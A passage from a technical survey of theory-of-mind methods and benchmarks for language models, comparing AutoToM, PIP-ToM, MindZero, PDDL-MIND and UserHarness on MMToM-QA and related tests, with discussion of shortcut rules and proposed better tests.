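With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 83.0% on MMToM-QA, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o alone. It answered 96.7% of belief questions and 69.3% of goal questions correctly. Later papers cite the 83.0% overall score, which comes from the June 2025 version of the paper. The first version gave 75.5%, or 45 fewer correct answers. A correction to how the program handled this test seems a more likely explanation than a general improvement to the algorithm, because AutoToM's scores on the other four tests stayed the same.

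Zhang and colleagues also removed or fixed parts of the method to see which ones mattered (accuracy in percent).

| Version of AutoToM | MMToM-QA | All five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 | 82.4 |
| Same model structure (POMDP) every time | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| Adds no variables to the first model | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Uses only the last time step | 76.5 | 69.1 |
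| Uses every time step | 76.2 | 77.9 |

Choosing a structure for each question produced only two more correct answers on MMToM-QA, where one structure suits nearly every question. It helped much more on tests with other kinds of questions. Even the weakest version scored 32 points above GPT-4o alone, so most of the improvement must come from the steps all the versions share: extracting a timeline, estimating probabilities separately and combining them by calculation.

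The last two rows also suggest that more evidence isn't always better. The final step alone was enough to reach 76.5%, as one might expect on a test where the last action determines the answer to every belief question. Using the whole search gave no improvement, perhaps because each additional step adds estimates that could be wrong.

BIP-ALM also uses a POMDP, but it scored 56.2% with GPT-4o, 26 points below AutoToM with the same fixed structure. Part of this gap may arise because the true world state can directly affect the probability of an action in BIP-ALM, but not in AutoToM when its model includes a belief.

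### Counting only what the person could know

PIP-ToM, which Liao and colleagues propose in *Who Knows What*, mainly improves on AutoToM at inferring goals, where AutoToM is weak. PIP-ToM keeps the same kind of probabilistic model, but an event can affect an estimate only if the relevant person had access to it, it came from a suitable kind of source, and it bears on the claim in question. For example, if Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the cabinet, this is evidence of what she said, but it doesn't establish that the magazine is there.

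The program keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, done, said and heard. It then adjusts the underlying model's estimates:

$$L^{\text{new}} = \min(1,\; L \cdot \Phi)$$

$L$ is the original estimate, between 0 and 1. The factor $\Phi$ is above 1 if the evidence supports the claim, below 1 if it contradicts the claim, and 1 if no evidence is relevant. Liao and colleagues describe these factors as heuristic adjustments and caution that the final scores may not be accurate probabilities.

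They compared PIP-ToM with AutoToM on identical input. Each cell below gives accuracy on beliefs and then on goals, in percent.

| Model | Alone | AutoToM | PIP-ToM | PIP-ToM overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7 / 32.3 | 96.7 / 69.3 | 99.7 / 90.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 / 49.7 | not reported | 99.7 / 91.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.7 / 44.7 | 79.3 / 50.7 | 90.3 / 78.0 | 84.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.7 / 27.3 | 76.3 / 49.0 | 93.3 / 81.3 | 87.3 |

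GPT-5.4 already answered belief questions well without PIP-ToM, but the method raised its accuracy on goal questions by almost 42 points. On Type 2.3, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 1.3% to 85.3%, or from one correct answer to 64. At least for this model, PIP-ToM largely fixed the error that SimToM and SymbolicToM did not. Goal questions that depend on the person's likely route remained comparatively difficult.

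The comparison with thought-tracing is less fair. Liao and colleagues list its score with GPT-4o as 58.1%, the average of its belief and goal scores without step-by-step reasoning. The better version of thought-tracing scored 69.0%.

Without the adjustments and the structured descriptions of each claim, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 96.7% on beliefs and 70.5% on goals, almost the same as AutoToM's. With the adjustments kept but allowed to draw on the whole story, including events the person couldn't know about, accuracy on goals fell to 76.0%. Both parts seem necessary for the improvement on goals.

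They also tested the limit on evidence more directly, using 50 stories from the Hi-ToM test. In each story, a person sees where an object is, and the object then moves to one of two new places, with or without the person seeing the move. When the person didn't see it, PIP-ToM gave the correct belief 99% of the time. Without the separate records of what each person knew, it still always tracked the object's true location but gave the correct belief only 22% of the time. In all 78 mistakes, it gave the true location as the person's belief.

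PIP-ToM got all four versions of a story right in 96% of cases, compared with 18% for AutoToM and 6% for GPT-4o alone. Having the correct world state was not enough. But PIP-ToM's input includes labels that it uses to decide who had access to each event, so this experiment is better evidence that it can apply limits on access than that it can infer them from an ordinary story.

### Rewarding good explanations during training

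These methods repeat the whole comparison of hypotheses for every question. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to make the comparison in a single pass. They reward the model for proposing mental states that would make the observed actions likely, without labeling the training data with people's true goals or beliefs.

In the general form of the method, the model proposes $N$ hypotheses $m_i$, each with a probability $q_i$, and receives the reward

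$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum rewards hypotheses that are plausible before the actions are observed and that explain those actions. The second is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards spreading probability over several hypotheses.

For example, Emily's first walk to a cabinet had a probability of 0.25 if she wanted the cupcake and 0.05 if she wanted the wine glass. The two goals start out equally likely, so the priors lower every reward by the same amount and can be left out. If the model gives the cupcake a probability of 1, its reward is −1.39. If it gives each goal 0.5, the reward is −1.50. The reward peaks at −1.20 when the model gives the cupcake 5/6, which is the posterior probability from Bayes' rule. The reward is therefore highest when the model has the right degree of confidence,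 provided that the likelihoods are accurate.

For household questions, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both the likelihoods and the priors. The small model produces 32 answers to each training question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. On MMToM-QA, the model is prompted for a single answer, a or b, so the reward probably depends mainly on how well the chosen statement explains the actions.

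Training raised Llama-3.2-3B from 34.8% to 77.8%, Llama-3.1-8B from 41.3% to 76.2% and Qwen3-4B from 42.8% to 72.7%. All three small models then scored higher than AutoToM did when it used the large Qwen model directly (67.5%). Training on many examples may have averaged out the large model's inconsistent judgements.

The models may also have learned regularities in the test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated 4,866 two-choice questions from Jin and colleagues' training set, which contains no example questions. In the questions about goals, one option was an object the person had seen and the other was an object the person hadn't. A model could therefore earn high rewards by always choosing the unseen object, which also works for most goal questions in MMToM-QA. The paper gives no scores by question type. The three models might do much worse if both options were objects the person hadn't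 seen.

A second experiment used a grid on which a simulated person brings two coloured blocks together. A planning program calculated the likelihoods, and training raised one model's score from 37.7% to 95.0%. The higher score may partly reflect more accurate likelihoods, but the task is also simpler because the person can see the whole grid.

### Cost, and what the improvement consists of

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also ran thought-tracing and AutoToM on all 600 MMToM-QA questions with several newer models. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a dash means they reported no result.

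| Model | Direct | Reasoning mode | Thought-tracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8 | – | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3 | – | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | – | 72.3 | 80.2 | – |

AutoToM needs a capable language model. Small models sometimes produced output that its program couldn't read, and the researchers then counted the two answers as equally likely, which pulls the score towards 50%. AutoToM scored 76.5% with GPT-5.2 and 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, lower than the 83.0% originally reported with the older GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts suit GPT-4o better. GPT-5.2's reasoning mode scored within three points of AutoToM, so an explicit procedure may add little for a model that already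 reasons well about these questions.

The methods differ greatly in how many model calls they need. A direct answer takes one call, as does an answer from a model trained with MindZero, and SimToM takes two. In thought-tracing, the number of calls grows with the length of the story. If the model extends and rates each of four hypotheses separately, a search with ten actions takes about 80 calls, plus those for the notes and summaries.

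Judging by the published computing figures, Qwen3-235B used about 1,800 tokens per question when answering directly, 8,900 with AutoToM, 48,000 with thought-tracing and 61,000 in reasoning mode. Reasoning mode was no more accurate than answering directly, so AutoToM's advantage with this model can't come simply from using more computation. Liao and colleagues report similar token counts with GPT-4o, at 8,000 for AutoToM and 7,000 for PIP-ToM. MindZero needs almost no extra computation per question, but its training used eight high-end graphics processors, four of them to run the large model that calculated the rewards.

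The best evidence that AutoToM improves the inference itself comes from outside MMToM-QA. Zhang and colleagues adapted two psychology studies in which people watched a figure move around a grid and judged what it wanted or believed. When the figure could see everything, GPT-4o's confidence in each possible goal correlated with people's judgements at 0.81, and AutoToM's at 0.93. When the figure could see only part of the grid, GPT-4o's correlations fell to 0.30 for desires and 0.04 for beliefs, while AutoToM's were 0.88 and 0.73. GPT-4o seems to have particular trouble inferring a desire and a belief together. But Baker and his co-authors used these studies to test models of the same family as AutoToM, so a good match with people is less surprising here than it would be on a new task.

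MMToM-QA's belief questions may hardly require inference. Liao and colleagues tested a version of PIP-ToM that skipped the probabilistic model whenever it could choose between the two answers by matching them to the evidence. Matching settled 290 of the 300 belief questions, all correctly. A few well-chosen assumptions about what counts as evidence are enough for these questions, as is the simple rule based on the last action.

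Better-organised input could also explain part of AutoToM's gain. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same information, but AutoToM turns it into a timeline before estimating probabilities, while GPT-4o alone worked from the long description. Their ablations don't include a test of GPT-4o answering directly from the timeline, which would show how much the timeline helps without any weighing of hypotheses.

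## How much of the difficulty is parsing and record-keeping

Two studies from 2026 test more directly how much it helps a language model to have the events laid out clearly. In both, a program does some of the work the model would otherwise do, and the remaining errors suggest which work was hard.

To answer an MMToM-QA question from the text, a model has to parse the story, working out that "strides towards the refrigerator, opens it" describes Karen opening a particular fridge. It also has to track where things are and what Karen has seen, and decide which goal or belief fits. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed.

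### Running the story as a program

Yi and colleagues built a system called PDDL-MIND to tell the steps apart. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation from the 1990s for stating when an action is possible and what it changes.

1. The language model translates the description of the apartment into a list of facts, such as that there is a salmon in the microwave.
2. It translates the person's behaviour into a list of actions. For a search like Karen's, the prompt allows only moving, opening and closing.
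3. A program carries out the actions one at a time. If an action isn't possible in the current state, the program skips it.
4. The language model receives the resulting record and the question, and reasons step by step to an answer.

The researchers wrote the rules for the actions in advance. The rule for opening something is roughly

$$\text{at}(a, l) \wedge \text{in}(c, l) \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{open}\;}\; \text{is-open}(c) \wedge \forall o\,\big[\text{in}(o, c) \to \text{seen}(a, o)\big]$$

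If person $a$ is at location $l$ and container $c$ is there too, the person can open it. The container is then open, and the person has seen every object $o$ inside. A similar rule adds whatever is in plain view when someone walks into a room. For Karen's search, the program produces this record:

| Step | Karen has now also seen |
|---|---|
| Start, in the kitchen | fridge, kitchen table, microwave |
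| Opens the fridge | two dish bowls, a bottle of wine |
| Opens the microwave | a salmon, a condiment bottle, a bag of chips |

The question is whether she wants the chips or a remote control. Only the chips are on the list, so a model that assumes people take what they are looking for can answer by checking the list.

The prompt for the last step has places for the account of Karen's actions, the record and the question, but not for the inventory of the apartment. So when GPT-4o answers, it apparently no longer has a description of what is in the containers Karen never opened, and it can't recall the locations of the objects in them.

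Checking the actions can keep a translation error from spoiling the record. The model translated Karen's walk to the fridge as a move from one room to another, as if the fridge were a room. The program skipped that action, and the rest of the record came out right. The model made a worse mistake in the story of David, who opens the fourth kitchen cabinet and then starts on the third. It listed the fourth cabinet among the rooms, so the program accepted his move there as a move out of the kitchen. The program then rejected all his later actions, because he had to be in the kitchen to open anything. GPT-4o had to infer his goal from a record in which he had not looked inside anything.

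### What the record improved

GPT-4o scored 61.4% on MMToM-QA with ordinary step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting. It scored 77.4% when given the parsed events without the states that follow from them, and 88.3% when given the full, verified record of events and states. The 88.3% figure appears to weight belief and goal questions equally. With that weighting, the first score is about 64.4%, so parsing added about 13 points and the verified record another 11. People scored lower from the text, at 82.5%, but they had to keep track of the search themselves.

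The scores by category show where the improvement came from (accuracy in percent).

| Model | Beliefs, step by step | Beliefs, PDDL-MIND | Goals, step by step | Goals, PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 91.0 | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.6 | 80.3 | 42.0 | 68.7 |

Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o and Claude is on the goal questions. Claude was already good at the belief questions and got no better at them. The paper contrasts record-keeping with "belief and counterfactual reasoning", but these two models had most of their trouble working out what the person wanted.

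A record helps only if it is reliable. Yi and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Discrete World Models, in which the language model itself describes how the state changes instead of following fixed rules. All three models did worse with it than with step-by-step prompting. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 36.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so misread answers or some systematic mistake may have contributed.

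In another version of PDDL-MIND, GPT-4o saw one example from the test and wrote the rules for the actions itself. It scored 74.9%, slightly less than with parsed events alone. The researchers had expected a larger drop. They suggest that the questions in such a test share so much structure that rules based on one example fit most of the others.

They then looked at 40 wrong answers from the full system with GPT-4o, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMA-ToM, the test with several people. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, as with David. In the other 27 the record was right but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it, as when it decided that Karen wanted the chips. The full system gets about 12% of questions wrong on these tests, so reasoning errors would explain wrong answers on about 8% of all questions. With only 40 cases, the share of wrong answers caused by reasoning errors could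 plausibly be anywhere from half to four-fifths.

### Answering by rules alone

Qian and colleagues had a program do even more of the work. Their method, UserHarness, reconstructs a person's search as a sequence of environment, observation, belief and action, and lets the person's belief change only in response to what they have observed.

The method tests each answer option by assuming it is true and looking for a contradiction with this sequence. Wanting the chips would contradict Mary's closing the cabinet that held them, while wanting a condiment bottle fits everything she did. One rule for belief questions is that someone who searches a container and keeps looking believes the object isn't in it.

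In the main version, a language model translates the story into facts the program can use, checks the program's argument for the chosen option, and answers the question itself if the program can't reach a conclusion. The researchers also built a version with no language model, in which fixed rules do everything from reading the text to choosing the answer. When these rules can't decide, the program picks a default option. Here is how the two versions compare on five tests, in percent.

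| Test | Rules alone | With Qwen3-32B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| MuMA-ToM | 93.67 | 95.78 | 2.11 |
| MMToM-QA | 91.33 | 98.00 | 6.67 |
| Hi-ToM | 86.42 | 87.08 | 0.66 |
| BigToM | 6.75 | 95.42 | 88.67 |

On MMToM-QA, the rules alone answered 548 of the 600 questions correctly, and adding Qwen3-32B brought the total to 588. The choice of language model made little difference. Scores ranged from 96.67% with the small Llama-3.1-8B to 98.50% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap of 11 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.33% when it answered directly. A score obtained with UserHarness therefore mostly measures UserHarness, not the language model it uses.

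Qian and colleagues refined the rules by looking at the test's stories, questions and answer options, but not at the correct answers. They acknowledge that the rules may exploit regularities in the data. Keeping the answers hidden is less of a safeguard here than on most tests, because anyone who knows the seven question types can work out which option is right. A solver could use the rule based on the last action for beliefs, the giveaway in the "if" clause for Type 2.2, and the preference for unseen objects for Types 2.1 and 2.3. If it guessed on Type 2.4, its expected score would be 93.75%, slightly higher than the 91.33% scored by the rule-only version of UserHarness. That version's score is impressive as a feat of parsing, since the program had to cope with GPT-4's varied wording. But the researchers tuned it to that wording, and it might do worse on stories they hadn't seen.

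The ledger prompt gives a model principles similar to UserHarness's in words, but GPT-5.4 scored only 62.83% with it, compared with 97.83% with UserHarness. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that a program has to maintain the record, rather than the model following a prompt. However, UserHarness has its own rules for each of the five tests, while the ledger prompt is the same for all of them, and this could account for some of the gap.

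Most of the remaining errors on MMToM-QA are on Type 2.4, the goal questions meant to depend on the person's likely route. Qian and colleagues suggest that getting from beliefs to future behaviour requires planning that their method doesn't capture. Missing information could also explain the errors, because Jin and colleagues designed these questions to depend on details that only the video shows, and UserHarness uses only the text. The weakness is modest, since even if all 12 errors with Qwen3-32B were on Type 2.4, its accuracy on that type would be 84%, compared with 68.3% for people who had only the text.

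### When models could overrule the program

If language models' understanding of these stories were more accurate than the program's rules, the models should be able to correct the program's mistakes. Qian and colleagues tested this by running UserHarness twice with each of several models. In the first run, the model could accept or reject the program's argument, but its verdict had no effect on the answer. In the second, a model that rejected the argument could substitute its own answer. Every model's average accuracy across the five tests was lower in the second run.

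Many of the arguments the models rejected were correct, and the models seldom fixed the wrong ones. Stronger models weren't reliably better at this. The researchers conclude that models react to local doubts or to another plausible reading of the story, even when the full sequence of events supports the program.

Part of the loss would occur even with a fairly good checker, because the program is so rarely wrong. Suppose the program gets 588 of 600 two-choice questions right, and a model checks every answer. If the model catches all 12 mistakes but also rejects 5% of the correct answers, it fixes 12 answers and makes about 29 right answers wrong. Even a checker that represents people's minds much better than the rules do could therefore lower the score. The experiment is good evidence against letting these models overrule the program, but weaker evidence that they reason badly about minds.

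### The case that the test measures record-keeping

Yi and colleagues conclude that tests like MMToM-QA mainly measure parsing and state tracking, and that limits on belief reasoning explain much less of the models' difficulty. Their results are good evidence for this. With equal weighting, GPT-4o gets 35.6% of the questions wrong by itself and 11.7% wrong when given a program's record of events. Some of the remaining errors are also parsing errors. If the 40 inspected failures are typical of MMToM-QA, parsing and tracking account for nearly four-fifths of GPT-4o's original errors.

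The stories also involve very few kinds of action. MMToM-QA uses 24 verbs, and the researchers found that 17 of them are equivalent to one of three actions in their rules. The other seven don't affect what happens. A model that can recognise those three actions and update the record after each one can do most of what the task requires. The rule-only version of UserHarness supports this conclusion, since it scores above 90% without a language model and therefore without anything a model might have learned about people.

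Length seems to be a difficulty of its own. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) gave language models planning tasks in the same household simulator. As the number of steps grew, accuracy dropped for OpenAI's o1-mini and for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Only the 405-billion-parameter Llama model maintained its accuracy. Because these tasks were about planning, not someone's mind, the results suggest that long household sequences are hard for many models whatever the question is.

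### Why the record is more than bookkeeping

The main problem with this argument is that the record lists everything the person has seen, and working out what someone has seen is arguably part of reasoning about their mind. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. If the experimenter told the child this, the test would be much easier, and few psychologists would say that the help had removed only record-keeping.

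In defence of Yi and colleagues, MMToM-QA uses a mechanical rule about rooms and open containers to determine what a person sees. The solver doesn't have to judge whether the person was distracted or forgot something. A program can apply the rule perfectly, so this part of the test requires very little understanding of minds.

But the record may also help by leaving things out. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) examined this with other theory-of-mind tests, giving language models correct information about which character had perceived what. The models still made avoidable mistakes about beliefs when the rest of the story was included, and in most cases they did significantly better when what the character hadn't perceived was removed. The paper compares this to inhibitory control, the ability to ignore what is irrelevant to the task. PDDL-MIND likewise seems to remove the contents of unopened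 containers before the model answers, so some of its gain may come from preventing perspective leakage, in which the model answers from the true world state.

The ablation with parsed events can't separate these effects. It removes every intermediate state at once, so GPT-4o has neither the program's check on the actions nor the list of what the person has seen. The 11-point difference between the two versions could come from losing either one.

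Lost facts also don't explain some of the original errors on goals well. For example, GPT-4 had to know what was in the last container to make its consistent errors on Type 2.3. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same mistake, a more accurate account of events can't be the only reason for their large gains on goals. The record may have prompted the right inference by explicitly listing the chips among the things the person had already seen.

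Of the 40 inspected failures, 27 were reasoning errors. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because PDDL-MIND removes most tracking errors and would therefore leave mostly errors of other kinds. The reasoning errors do show that a correct record isn't always enough. In Karen's case, the record had everything GPT-4o needed, and GPT-4o stated the right inference but then dropped it.

More generally, the success of fixed rules on MMToM-QA doesn't show how an unaided language model arrives at its answers. A program can pass the Sally-Anne test by looking up the last place where Sally saw the marble, but that doesn't show that four-year-olds pass it the same way. The rules' success does show that a high score isn't proof of anything beyond such rules, because a model that scores 95% could be either reasoning about the person or applying a few regularities.

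Qian and colleagues address the charge that their method is just a symbolic shortcut. They say they included the rule-only version to measure how much rules can do alone, and they accept that some tests "may overestimate genuine model-level theory-of-mind competence". But they argue that rules are not enough in more complex settings, where a language model is still needed to interpret ambiguous events, intentions and social goals. They also say that high accuracy with UserHarness doesn't mean current systems have a human-like theory of mind.

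The concession is well supported, but the defence depends almost entirely on BigToM. Across the other four tests, adding Qwen3-32B improved the score by an average of 2.4 points. On BigToM the rules scored 6.75%, far worse than guessing. A program that simply could not parse the stories should score close to chance, so its default answer was probably systematically wrong. Much of the 88.67-point gap may reflect that default rather than the complexity of the test. On MMToM-QA, the language model's contribution was 40 questions out of 600.

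### An audit that found no shortcut

A third team, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), came to the opposite view and classed MMToM-QA as free of shortcuts, meaning simple rules that give the right answer without any reasoning about minds. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, they checked eight theory-of-mind tests and found such rules in four. In one of the four, Hi-ToM, a rule about the object's location when a character leaves was 95% accurate.

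The researchers give a language model a small sample of questions and answers, and it proposes possible shortcuts. They turn each one into a short program and run it on other questions. They count a rule as a shortcut if it beats guessing by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant. They also check whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predict the right answer.

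By that standard, the audit would not flag a solver that reads only the questions in MMToM-QA, because its expected score of 64.6% is less than 15 points above chance. The audit should have flagged the rule based on the last action, which answers every belief question correctly and would score about 75% even with guesses on every goal question. It presumably missed this rule because the language model never proposed it. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts and warn that some may remain undiscovered. The rule-only score of 91.33% is much stronger evidence about MMToM-QA than the audit finding nothing.

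The last-action rule gives the answer a sensible observer would generally give, since people usually open a fridge because they think what they want might be inside. The Hi-ToM rule also gives sensible answers in many cases. Both are still shortcuts because they work without any check on whether they should apply to the situation, and MMToM-QA has no belief questions in which the last-action rule fails.

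Zhong and colleagues also argue that questions about intentions are harder to answer with shortcuts than questions that require only tracking. MMToM-QA is at best a partial example of this, because its Type 2.2 questions are about what someone wants, yet a solver can answer all of them from the question alone.

### Tests that could settle the matter

The most direct test would change what goes into the record. GPT-4o could receive the verified positions of all the objects without the list of what the person has seen, and then the list without the positions. If it did well with the positions alone, keeping track of the world would be the main difficulty. If it needed the list, at least part of the difficulty would be working out another person's view. A third version could keep both and restore the apartment's inventory, to measure how much the model gains from not seeing it. The experiment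 in *Perceptions to Beliefs* resembles this last comparison, but Yi and colleagues don't report any of the three for MMToM-QA.

Giving people the same record would also help, since some of their errors on the plain text probably came from losing track of a long list of cabinets. If the record raised their accuracy as well, the comparison between 88.3% and 82.5% would be weak evidence of who reasons better about minds.

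New question templates would test the rules themselves. Both objects in a goal question could be ones the person hasn't seen, so that choosing the unseen object no longer works. A person could open a cupboard to put something away, and a solver that always infers that the person expects to find something there would be wrong. The researchers would have to finalize their rules before seeing the new questions. Neither the PDDL-MIND paper nor the UserHarness paper reports such a test. Yi and colleagues did exclude the examples they used to design their rules and prompts, but the remaining questions are of the same seven types. They say their gains may partly reflect a good fit between the test and their rules, and they encourage others to try different ones. They also propose tests in which the same verb has different effects in different contexts, such as moving a ball to a basket and moving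 a piece in chess.

The closest thing to such a test changes the setting but keeps the questions the same. Zhong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 80% of the MMToM-QA questions and tested it on the rest. Given video and text, the model scored 45.0% before training, 74.3% after fine-tuning on the correct answers, and 83.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning in writing and then answering correctly. They then moved the searches from apartments to five other settings, including a medieval castle, outer space and the Wild West. The fine-tuned model's score fell by about seven points on average, and the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell by about two.

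The fine-tuned model had evidently learned something specific to apartments, while most of what the second model learned carried over to other settings. This doesn't show that either model learned to reason about the person, because a preference for unseen objects would work as well in a castle as in an apartment. Both models had also trained on the benchmark's own questions, so they could have learned which kind of answer tends to be right.

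Zhong and colleagues ran a more demanding check on two other tests, OpenToM and ToMATO, by making a small change to each story that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the fine-tuned model lost 17 points and the model trained with reinforcement learning lost eight. A similar edit to MMToM-QA could take the wine glass off the table that Emily walks past and put it in a closed cabinet. Her actions would stay the same, but walking past the table would no longer count against her wanting a wine glass.

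## Tests with several people, plans and real choices

MMToM-QA consists of two-choice questions about one person's search, and each requires inferring the person's goal or belief from what they did. A household assistant also has to predict what someone will do next from what they believe, and then choose something useful to do itself. Researchers have built tests for both steps, and others in which people talk to, help and mislead each other.

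### Predicting what someone will do next

BigToM, one of the tests that Qian and colleagues used, includes questions about a character's next action. Gandhi, Franken and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They designed a template that links what a character wants, perceives, believes and does to an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template. The 200 resulting stories each yield 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 questions.

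In the question about Kavya, a florist, the model is told that she arranges roses that a monkey has damaged, and it must infer what she believes. In a forward version, the model would instead be told whether she saw the monkey, and it would have to predict whether she will use the roses or replace them.

Forward questions of this kind have become easy for language models. In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern as people's but were less reliable, and that other models struggled. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports near-maximum scores on the forward questions for three models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so its experiments cover only the backward questions. The high forward scores are encouraging for inverse planning, which needs only forward judgements from the language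 model.

A high score on these questions is still weak evidence that a model can anticipate people at home. The stories are only a few sentences long, and a model could probably answer most of the forward questions by assuming that someone who missed the change carries on as before. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a more systematic check. For all 243 combinations of nine beliefs, three desires and nine world states, GPT-4o predicts which container a man called Jason would open. If Jason's belief and desire stay the same, moving the objects without his knowledge shouldn't change the prediction.

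Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also separate the steps in *SimpleToM*, asking what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour was reasonable. They report a gap between inferring a mental state and applying it to behaviour.

### Inferring a goal from part of a plan

Many models do worse on MMToM-QA's goal questions than on its belief questions. If hidden beliefs are the main reason goals are hard to infer, models should do well on problems without hidden beliefs. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models on such problems, which involve stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and running robots at a dock.

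The model reads the rules in PDDL, the starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the actions someone took, in order but with gaps. It gives each goal a likelihood and names the most likely one, or all of them if several tie. The answer counts as correct if it includes the true goal.

For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. If the only way to get hot water is to fill the kettle, filling the kettle is a landmark for making tea. The program scores each goal $G$ by how many of its landmarks appear in the observed actions $O$:

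$$\text{score}(G, O) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks of } G \text{ in } O}{\text{number of landmarks of } G}$$

The table shows accuracy in percent over all four kinds of problem, by the share of the actions that the model saw.

| | 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
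| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is partly an effect of the scoring. Given 10% of the actions, it named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. Given all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B also named 1.3, so its 96.9% score reflects success in identifying the goal.

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and fails to use new evidence. But their prompt makes the model give its scores before its explanation. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, and wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem to GPT-4o's 900 or so. This reasoning may explain some of the difference between the two models' results, and the researchers leave open whether GPT-4o would improve if it could reason first.

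The prompt also doesn't mention that actions may be missing. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes flagged a gap, labelled the sequence impossible and gave no answer. For many problems it returned nothing at all. Its scores are therefore a poor measure of its ability to infer goals.

Still, these results suggest that inferring a goal from actions is difficult even when the problem doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. They are weaker evidence about homes, because each block problem has only about 20 possible goals, and a planner that stacks blocks, unlike a person, doesn't get distracted or change its mind.

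*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) reintroduces false beliefs. It simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly think some of them are closed. A neural network (not a language model) estimates a walker's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then predicts the current destination. After seeing half of the route, its first guess was right 36% of the time. A version without the belief component came within one percentage point of the full model.

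In this setting, then, a model can predict where people are going almost as well without representing their beliefs. The belief component is useful for predicting what a walker would do if they believed something else. When the researchers edited it to mark a place as closed, the network gave that place a lower probability. The network predicts destinations, not the next step, and the study's walkers keep the same beliefs throughout a walk, whereas someone searching a kitchen learns something from each cupboard.

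### Helping, hindering and misleading

When two people share a home, what they say is also evidence of their goals and beliefs, though they may be lying. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use such evidence, with 225 interactions between two people in the VirtualHome simulator. It has 900 questions with three options each, so random guessing would get about 33% right. The questions are split equally among what a person believes about the world, whether a person is helping, hindering or acting independently, and what one person thinks the other wants.

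In one example, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet. The video shows him looking there and finding none. Her advice has two possible explanations.

| Jessica wants to | She thinks the magazine is | Sending Kevin to the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| help | in the cabinet | expected |
| help | somewhere else | hard to explain |
| hinder | in the cabinet | hard to explain |
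| hinder | somewhere else | expected |

Like Emily's search, Jessica's advice rules out some combinations of goal and belief but doesn't establish either one. The question therefore supplies her belief. If Jessica knows what is inside the cabinet, is she trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him or indifferent to his goals? In that case she knows the magazine isn't there, so the answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

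A belief question instead gives a person's goal and asks what that person believed. For example, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If she was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have thought the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, because she would have meant to send him to the wrong place and helped him only by accident.

In an example of the third type, David has just put a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. Each option pairs a belief about what David wants with a social goal. In the correct option, she thinks he wants the book on the coffee table and is helping him. The other two options contradict themselves. In one, she thinks the book is already where he wants it but moves it to help him. In the other, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table but moves it there to hinder him. A solver could therefore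 answer this example from the options alone. If many of the others follow the same pattern, a high score on them would require little understanding of the scene.

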